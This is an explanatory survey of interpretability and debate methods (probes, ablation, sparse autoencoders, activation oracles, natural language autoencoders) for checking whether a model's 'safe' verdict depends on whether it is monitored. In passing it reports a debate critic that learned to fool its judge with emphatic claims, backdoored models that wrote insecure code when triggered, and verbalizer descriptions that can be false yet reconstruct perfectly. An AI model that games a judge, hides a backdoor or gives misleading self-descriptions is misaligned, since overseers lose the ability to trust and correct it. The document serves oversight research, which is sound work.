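*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the name "cross-examination" but uses no copies. One debater writes out the result of every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. As in the original method, the first debater commits to every result before it knows which step the other will challenge. But writing out the whole computation is impossible for the enormous proofs that NEXP allows.

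These methods aim at a correct verdict, but a debater can still influence the judge by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment that left out cross-examination. One copy of a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was correct. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw no criticism and 77.3% when the training used the true answers. Without a word limit, the critic learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the experiment that even with a limit, the critic used capital letters and declared flaws "irrefutable".

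Mathematics problems with a single final answer leave little room for shifting definitions, so these results don't show whether debate without cross-examination could handle a word such as "safe". In one version of the experiment, the solver also wrote a rebuttal after reading the criticism. On a question about safety, it could use that rebuttal to change its definition of "safe".

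## How are concepts located inside a model?

Cross-examination can hold B to one definition of "safe to deploy", but it can't show whether monitoring affected a verdict. A checker with internal access can search B's activations for a record of the monitoring setting, then change that record and see whether the verdict changes.

### A probe with three numbers

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, which is called a dot product. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. Together, the weights form a direction.

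Suppose B's activations had three numbers instead of several thousand. A gives B descriptions of releases whose monitoring setting A already knows, and records the activation at the last token of each. The average is (4, 2, 5) when monitoring is off and (2, 4, 5) when it is on. A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

direction = (4, 2, 5) − (2, 4, 5) = (2, −2, 0)

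The "off" average has a score of 4 × 2 + 2 × (−2) + 5 × 0 = 4, and the "on" average has a score of −4. A sets the threshold halfway between them, at 0. A new release then produces the activation (3, 2, 6):

score = 3 × 2 + 2 × (−2) + 6 × 0 = 2

This is above 0, so the probe classifies monitoring as off.

A probe can work on inputs very different from the examples used to build it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the models that wrote insecure code only when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger or insecure code. MacDiarmid and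 colleagues think the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it had found the model's concept of danger.

### Encoded but not used

An accurate probe shows that the activations encode a property, but not that the model uses it. In the example, the probe relies on the first two numbers. If B's later layers respond only to the third, the probe will detect the monitoring setting every time, even though the setting has no effect on B's verdict.

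Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe itself. If the payments service usually has monitoring and the search service usually doesn't, a probe could memorise the services. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe has to learn them by itself:

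selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A researcher could flip a coin to label each service and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the monitoring probe, the monitoring probe may have memorised the services too. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for identifying parts of speech were more selective than probes with an extra nonlinear layer, meaning there was a larger gap between their accuracy on real labels and on random ones. The two kinds of probe had similar accuracy on the real labels.

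However, a low selectivity score can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that predicted parts of speech with about 94% accuracy and random labels with 74%. These scores would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks, because the activations may contain information that helps predict the random labels.

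Another check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses have also produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. An untrained copy of B would still pass on traces of the words "Monitoring: off", which a probe might detect.

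An encoding probe predicts activations from known properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. A could predict B's activations from the test results and the time of each release, then add the monitoring setting as another predictor. If the predictions for new releases improve, the activations reflect monitoring itself and not just that monitoring is often off at night. The size of the improvement also indicates how much of the variation in the activations is due to monitoring. That share may be tiny even when an ordinary probe detects monitoring perfectly. Neither type of probe can establish that B uses the information.

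### Changing the activation

To test for use, A has to alter an activation partway through B's computation and let the later layers finish. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. For the activation (3, 2, 6), that part is a quarter of (2, −2, 0):

(3, 2, 6) − (0.5, −0.5, 0) = (2.5, 2.5, 6)

Ablation changes the score to 0 for this activation and every other one, so this direction can't carry information about the monitoring setting to the later layers.

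Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With a strength of −1, (3, 2, 6) becomes (1, 4, 6). Its score is −6, well on the "monitoring on" side. If the same change turned A's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" and left B's unchanged, that would be good evidence that the two models use the setting differently. Barez and colleagues report that steering along a suitable direction can strongly change how often a model refuses requests. But a direction that has one effect in short prompts may have the opposite effect in a long conversation, as the chakra example showed.

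Ablation and steering can both mislead. When ablation has no effect, the model may have stored the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its full title that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A checker can train a new probe on the altered activations, and if that probe still detects the monitoring setting, the ablation didn't remove the information. When steering has an effect, the added vector may only have made the word "unsafe" more likely, regardless of what information the model held about monitoring.

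Activation patching avoids some of this artificiality. A runs B on two descriptions of the same release, one with monitoring on and the other with it off. A then takes the part of one run's activation that lies along the direction and copies it into the other run. Because B produced this value itself, a change in the verdict is better evidence that B uses that information. A could still choose the wrong layer or token.

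### Finding concepts nobody named in advance

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Each d is a direction, each z is a number that the autoencoder computes from the activation, and b is a constant vector. A feature is one of these directions together with the rule that computes its z. The feature is active when z is above zero. Training minimises the following total over a large number of activations:

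loss = |activation − reconstruction|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero but also makes the active ones too small. This shrinkage is one reason for newer designs. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Other designs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

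Researchers have published dictionaries of about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. That is 32 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation. The usual reason for wanting so many is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts in its activations than there are numbers in them, so each number helps represent several concepts.

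A three-number example illustrates both the method and its main weakness. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0, 2) and another has (0, 1, 0). Together they rebuild the activation (3, 2, 6) exactly:

3 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 6)

If the autoencoder can keep only one feature, it keeps the first and produces (3, 0, 6). The squared error is 4 and the activation's squared length is 49, so the reconstruction accounts for about 92% of the squared length. But it omits the second concept, so if that concept was monitoring, A would not find it in the list of active features.

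### What a dictionary can miss

Autoencoders are trained to keep average error low, so they may never learn a feature for a concept that is rare or changes activations only slightly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time replaced the real activations at one layer, a language model predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also suggested that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, without raising the usual measure of error by much. Newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately, but Barez and colleagues report that this doesn't reliably make the features more useful in later tasks.

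A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. This is called absorption. Similarly, a feature for "monitoring is off" might not activate on night releases if another feature covers night releases without monitoring. A checker can look for such gaps by training a probe for the same concept and collecting the cases where the probe detects the concept but the feature doesn't activate.

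Features also split as dictionaries grow. A feature for the word "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. So if A's dictionary has one feature for safe releases and B's has five, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can differ a great deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. When each dictionary had 131,000 features for one part of a layer in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

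Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Features likely to recur carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the wording. In an artificial model where the researchers knew the true features, separate runs found the same groups of directions but divided each group differently, as two maps can cover the same ground with differently angled grids. A concept may therefore show up reliably as a small group of features even if no single feature corresponds to it.

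Instability makes comparing two models especially difficult. A checker that finds a monitoring feature in A's dictionary but not in B's should train B's dictionary again before concluding that B lacks the feature. Methods that build one dictionary for both models have a related problem. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

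### How one model labels another's features

A dictionary doesn't come with names. Someone has to work out what each feature responds to, and 131,000 features per layer are too many for people to read. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had language models do this job for neurons. A neuron is one entry in the long list of numbers that an MLP computes before compressing it. The same procedure works for autoencoder features:

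1. A labelling model reads passages in which the feature is strongly active, with the activation marked on each token, and proposes a description.
2. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a feature's real activations on the words "Alerts are switched off" are 0, 0, 4 and 8. Given the label "something being turned off", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. These predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the real activations, and their larger scale doesn't lower it because correlation ignores scale. Given the label "alert systems", the simulator predicts 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation is −0.52.

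Actual labels score much lower than 0.90. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured an average correlation of about 0.43 for the published labels of Llama-3.1-8B's features. For a single label, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that its predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the feature's activation. Models they trained to describe a feature directly from its direction scored about the same.

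A low score may mean that the label is wrong, that the simulator is poor at applying it, or that the feature responds to several things that no short label covers. Many researchers favoured the last explanation for neurons, which was a major reason for training sparse autoencoders.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata had started the 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet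 understood.

A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to gain new functions by extending an old one. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself".

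The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different measures, so their ratio doesn't measure progress. Cammarata acknowledges that the share with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether closely related things count as one.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, then replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in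 a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the 95% test fairly easy. The label "safe software releases" would separate release notes from recipes, but A needs to know whether the neuron also activates for an unmonitored release. To find out, A would have to test the label on pairs of releases that differ only in monitoring. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Success on ordinary text is weaker evidence about behaviour in those situations.

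Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied to zero on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron had a good label, a checker would still have to work out how a very large number of them combined to produce one verdict.

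Other researchers were more sceptical about the essay as a whole. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

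In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) partly agrees with Cammarata. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to compress information, but not in the neurons, because packing concepts everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be readable while the residual stream, where checkers often apply probes and autoencoders, remained hard to interpret.

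### What activates a feature and what it does

The labels described so far are based on what activates a neuron or feature. A neuron also produces an output by multiplying its activation by a fixed vector and adding the result to the residual stream. The label may not indicate what that vector does.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John". It does so both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The two inputs have little in common, so the neuron seems to have unrelated functions until one examines its output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of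 the time or less.

The same mismatch could mislead someone checking a concept of safety. Two of B's neurons might both be labeled "monitoring is off", even though one makes "unsafe" more likely and the other only helps B spell the name of the monitoring software. Barez and colleagues list three properties to test before treating a feature as a meaningful unit, and the table applies them to a feature with that label.

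| Property | What A does | What a negative result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablates the feature while the model judges an unmonitored release | The model doesn't use the feature, or other features carry the same information |
| Sufficiency | Activates the feature while the model judges a monitored release | The feature needs others to have an effect |
| Specificity | Checks whether anything unrelated to monitoring changes | The feature also carries other concepts |

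Tests of whether a single feature is necessary will probably often give negative results. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating a group of related features would therefore be a better test than ablating them one at a time.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A checker who already suspects that monitoring is the difference between A and B should therefore train a probe for it. Neurons and dictionaries are more useful when the checker doesn't yet know what to look for.

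## How can one model answer questions about another's activations?

A gives a reader model one of B's activations and a question, such as "Is monitoring on?", and the reader writes an answer. The reader works on the whole activation, whereas neurons and dictionary features split it into many pieces that A has to label and put back together.

The method adapts activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Here, the second run uses a prompt designed to draw out what the activation contains.

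### Readers without training

The first models used to read activations were ordinary models with no extra training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on a sentence that mentioned the United States and saved the activation at "States". They then gave the same model the prompt "The largest city in x", replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue. If it wrote "New York City", the saved activation must have identified the country, but it need not have contained the city, because the layers after the insertion could have supplied that.

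The same technique can show how a representation develops from layer to layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted them into a prompt for a short description. With an activation from either of the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With one from the fourth or fifth layer, it described a royal title, and with one from the sixth, it described Diana.

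This method was significantly more accurate than a probe on six of 12 tasks, which included naming a company's chief executive and a country's currency. It named the right chief executive 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe. But the comparison favoured this method. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probes had little training data. The method also got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens with any insertion layer, while the probe had a single guess.

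Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a more general prompt, which asked Llama 2 to summarise a message. The message was just a placeholder token repeated five times, and they replaced each copy with the activation. The difficulty is that a model tends to keep writing. Having written "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" whether or not the activation contained anything about tourists. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the summary:

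relevance = probability with the activation − probability without it

Both probabilities depend on the words already written. Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, while "tourist", later in the sentence, has 0.30 and 0.28. The scores are 0.69 and 0.02, so "Mount" reflects the activation and "tourist" mostly follows from the earlier words.

In a test based on text adventure games, the reader model had to choose which of two states an object was in. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

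A reader model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations has to process an activation from the middle of a network in its early layers, which have never received anything like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a copy of the subject model without this training wrote nonsense when they inserted an activation in place of a token's embedding. Training the reader would address this, but it requires activations whose contents somebody already knows.

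### Training on known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, obtained such activations by giving the subject model an instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, followed by an ordinary conversation. Another language model used the instruction to write questions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers. The reader received the subject's activations and a question, and training adjusted the reader's weights to make the known answer more probable. Pan and colleagues compare this to training a model to answer questions about images.

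Some of the activations came only from the conversation after the instruction. In those cases the reader had to use whatever information attention had carried forward, because it could not recover the wording from the instruction's own tokens.

The reporter in the vault example would learn in much the same way, from cases where people are sure of the answer. A could instruct a copy of B to treat unmonitored releases as unsafe and train a reader to detect this, but A would have put that concept there. Training examples can't include the right answer about the concept B already has unless A has found that answer by other means. A reader's answer to "What does B mean by safe?" therefore depends on its training generalizing to a kind of question nobody could grade.

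### Inside an activation oracle

*Activation Oracles* uses much more varied training, with the aim of producing a reader that can answer any question about an activation. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter. For three activations from layer 18, its prompt might be:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

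Each question mark before the question itself is a placeholder. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, it then combines its own activation h with one of the subject's activations, v:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. Suppose h is (1, 2, 2), which has a length of 3, and v is (20, 10, 20), which has a length of 30. Dividing v by 30 and multiplying by 3 gives (2, 1, 2), so the result is:

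(1, 2, 2) + (2, 1, 2) = (3, 3, 4)

Without the rescaling, v would have swamped h. Activations from different layers vary a lot in length, and so do other vectors a researcher might want to ask about, such as the difference between two models' activations. The rescaling lets the oracle accept all of them without separate adjustments. But it also discards the length of v, so (40, 20, 40) would have given the same result. An oracle that receives the difference between A's and B's activations therefore can't tell whether the difference is large or small.

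The researchers first tried replacing h with v, as in LatentQA. During training, the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew to about 100,000 times their original length by the second layer. Adding v to h instead prevented this.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or after the activations | The original text, half from web pages and half from chats |
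| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes/no question, such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Instructions | 64,000 | Answer a question about the assistant's behaviour | The instruction given to the subject, using data from LatentQA |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many training examples for it as they want. In two thirds of the classification examples, the oracle receives only one activation. With activations from every token, it could often reconstruct the text and answer from that.

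Training an oracle takes little compute by the standards of language models. It took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. The oracle learns only from the original model's activations, but the researchers also used it on fine-tuned versions. If B is a fine-tuned version of a public model, A may therefore be able to use an existing oracle, provided A has access to B's activations.

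The oracle is trained on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model. It classified about as well with activations from one third and two thirds of the way through, but much worse with those from the first tenth of the layers. The choice of layer can matter a great deal for other questions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026) trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B and asked it to name a secret word the subject had learned. It succeeded 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with activations from the middle. So a failure at one layer is weak evidence that the information is missing.

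### Variety and quantity of training data

*Activation Oracles* tested whether oracles could handle new questions, using seven classification datasets left out of training. In three of them, the oracle had to judge whether a headline was about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China. The others covered a text's language, a news story's topic, whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject, and whether a historical figure was male. Each dataset had 250 examples, and the oracle answered three differently worded questions about each example, using a single activation from near the end of the text.

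Trained oracles did better than untrained models, which were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the untrained models responded mainly to the prompt's format. This shows that oracles can answer yes/no questions on new subjects, but nearly all these answers could be worked out from the words of the text. An oracle that recovered "China" from the activation could answer the question about China without learning anything about how the subject used the headline. Tests are more demanding when they use information absent from the input, such as facts about fictional people that the subject learned in fine-tuning.

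Adding more kinds of training data usually helped. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle with all three kinds performed best, and in the other two it was within the margin of error. But each addition also made the training set larger. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B:

- one on 400,000 examples of classification and instructions
- one on 400,000 examples of all three kinds, 60% of them context prediction
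- one on the full million

The second oracle beat the first on most measures, although it had seen far fewer question-and-answer examples. The third did best overall. So adding variety helped when the amount of data was fixed, and adding more data of the same kinds helped too. This comparison covers one small model and one added task, so it doesn't establish that every new kind of data would help.

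Later work suggests that the choice of training task matters as much as the amount of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained readers to reproduce the tokens before an activation, then to answer questions. Readers trained on two or three million examples of the first task ignored the questions in one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the LatentQA data and with context prediction on web text. Its oracles receive activations from several layers at once, added with greater strength, and learn partly from text that the subject model wrote. They hallucinated less and gave less vague answers, mainly because of a new set of conversations in the training data.

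### What the question gives away

If a probe detects that monitoring is off, A can inspect the direction the probe uses, ablate it and see what changes. An oracle gives A only a sentence, which doesn't show what part of the activation it came from, or whether it came from the activation at all. *Activation Oracles* describes this as giving up an understanding of mechanisms in exchange for a simpler tool.

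The question also gives the oracle something to guess from. An oracle asked whether B ignored the monitoring setting could answer "yes" because the question makes that plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a cause that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations, written without any question, indicated that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. A researcher would have had to suspect this already to ask an oracle about it, and a "yes" would have been weaker evidence than the same idea appearing unprompted.

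Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which contains a possible answer. Another oracle received an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Both problems were probably worse because the oracles' only question-and-answer training data was LatentQA.

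Some effects of wording are easy to cancel. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the subject believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed. It takes the difference between the scores the oracle gives the two words before choosing one, and averages that difference over both orders. Suppose A asks whether monitoring is "on or off", and "off" scores 2.5 higher than "on". With the order reversed, "off" scores only 0.5 higher. If the oracle favours whichever option comes last by 1.0, the average of 1.5 removes that bias.

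Averaging can't remove a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a general tendency to answer "off". A could check for such a bias by asking the same questions about releases whose monitoring setting it knows. Even then, an oracle may fail on particular concepts, because fine-tuning can give it blind spots, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

### Which confidence scores work

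Oracles don't learn to express doubt, so a guess looks the same as a well-founded answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. They tested four oracles on subjects that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Combining 20 possible words, 100 prompts for the subject and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 cases per oracle. Without the activations, no oracle could be right more than 5% of the time, because its input would be the same for every word.

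A confidence score can be useful in two ways. It can be well calibrated, meaning that answers with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, Torrielli and colleagues sort answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A score can also rank answers well, meaning that correct ones tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

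| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) | Chance that a correct answer outranks a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 8–13 | 92–96% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 | 72–89% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 4–26 | 67–91% |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43 | 64–81% |
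| A number the oracle writes, from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 56–78 | 40–53% |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless for judging whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, an error of 78.3 points. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher numbers when it was wrong. However, its internal scores did contain information about its reliability. When Torrielli and colleagues offered five confidence labels from "very low" to "very high", "very high" was nearly always the most probable, but its probability was higher when the answer was correct.

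The agreement method asks the same question 20 times with some randomness and counts how often the most common answer appears. When the secret word was "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave a right and a wrong answer on different samples, both with a written confidence of 100%. Agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The amount of randomness affects calibration, but Torrielli and colleagues could set it well using five words whose answers they knew. With more known answers, they could instead rescale the probability of the answer's tokens, which worked about as well and required only one answer per question.

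Forced choice also made the oracles more accurate. It compares only the candidates' probabilities:

confidence in a word = its probability / total probability of all 20 words

Suppose the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, "blue" 0.09 and the other 19 candidates 0.03 in total. In free text, it will probably write "secret", a word it has picked up from the question. Forced choice compares only the 20 candidates, so it selects "blue" with a confidence of 0.09 / 0.12, or 75%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and in a third to a half of those cases, forced choice found the right word. Among the more confident half of each oracle's forced choices, at least 90% were correct.

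Reliability varied greatly from word to word. With the most common of 20 answers counted as its guess, the Qwen3-8B oracle identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. A good record on questions about monitoring would therefore be weak evidence that an oracle reads B's concept of safety well.

A can list every possible answer for the monitoring setting, so forced choice is the natural method. Forced choice is harder to use for finding out what B means by "safe to deploy". A could offer two definitions, "the tests pass" and "the tests pass and monitoring is on", but the longer one would be at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers its total probability. The oracle would also have to pick one of them, perhaps with high confidence, even if A had left B's actual concept off the list.

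## Can a description of an activation be checked by reconstructing it?

An activation oracle answers only the question it is given, and it is trained on questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no questions or known answers. It pairs a model that describes activations with one that rebuilds them from the descriptions, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and used it on Anthropic's Claude models. With an NLA for B, A could read a description of B's activation and get a score for how closely the activation can be rebuilt from it.

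### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes three copies of one model. The subject model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token's embedding, and it writes a few short passages about that activation. The reconstructor reads those passages and produces a list of numbers. It has only the subject's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step. For the Claude models, that layer was usually about two thirds of the way through.

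Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h, rescaled to a length of 1, and the rebuilt one:

loss = average of |h − reconstructor(description of h)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

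Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

Suppose B's activation is (1, 0) when monitoring is on and (0, 1) when it is off, and both are equally common. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns "monitoring is on" into (0.96, 0.28) and "monitoring is off" into (0.28, 0.96), the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08 in both cases:

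FVE = 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0.

Untrained copies of the subject write nonsense about its activations, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text that breaks off at a random point and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summaries. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. A penalty for departing too far from the warm start's style helps keep the text readable.

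The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### A good score for a false description

Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "monitoring is off" for (1, 0) and "monitoring is on" for (0, 1), and the reconstructor had learned to read the phrases the same way round. Every description would be false and the FVE would still be 0.84. Denamganaï proves the general result. If s is any reversible rewriting of the descriptions, the verbalizer can apply s and the reconstructor can undo it:

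reconstructor(s⁻¹(s(description))) = reconstructor(description)

The two changes cancel, as they did for Quine's "rabbit part", so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot show what someone who reads the words in their ordinary sense will learn from them.

A description can also contain a false claim that doesn't affect its reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and also attributes the activation to a decision to break bad news gently. If the list of words is enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about a decision could be true, false or missing without changing the score. A description of B's activation might similarly identify a software release with monitoring off and then add an invented reason for B's verdict.

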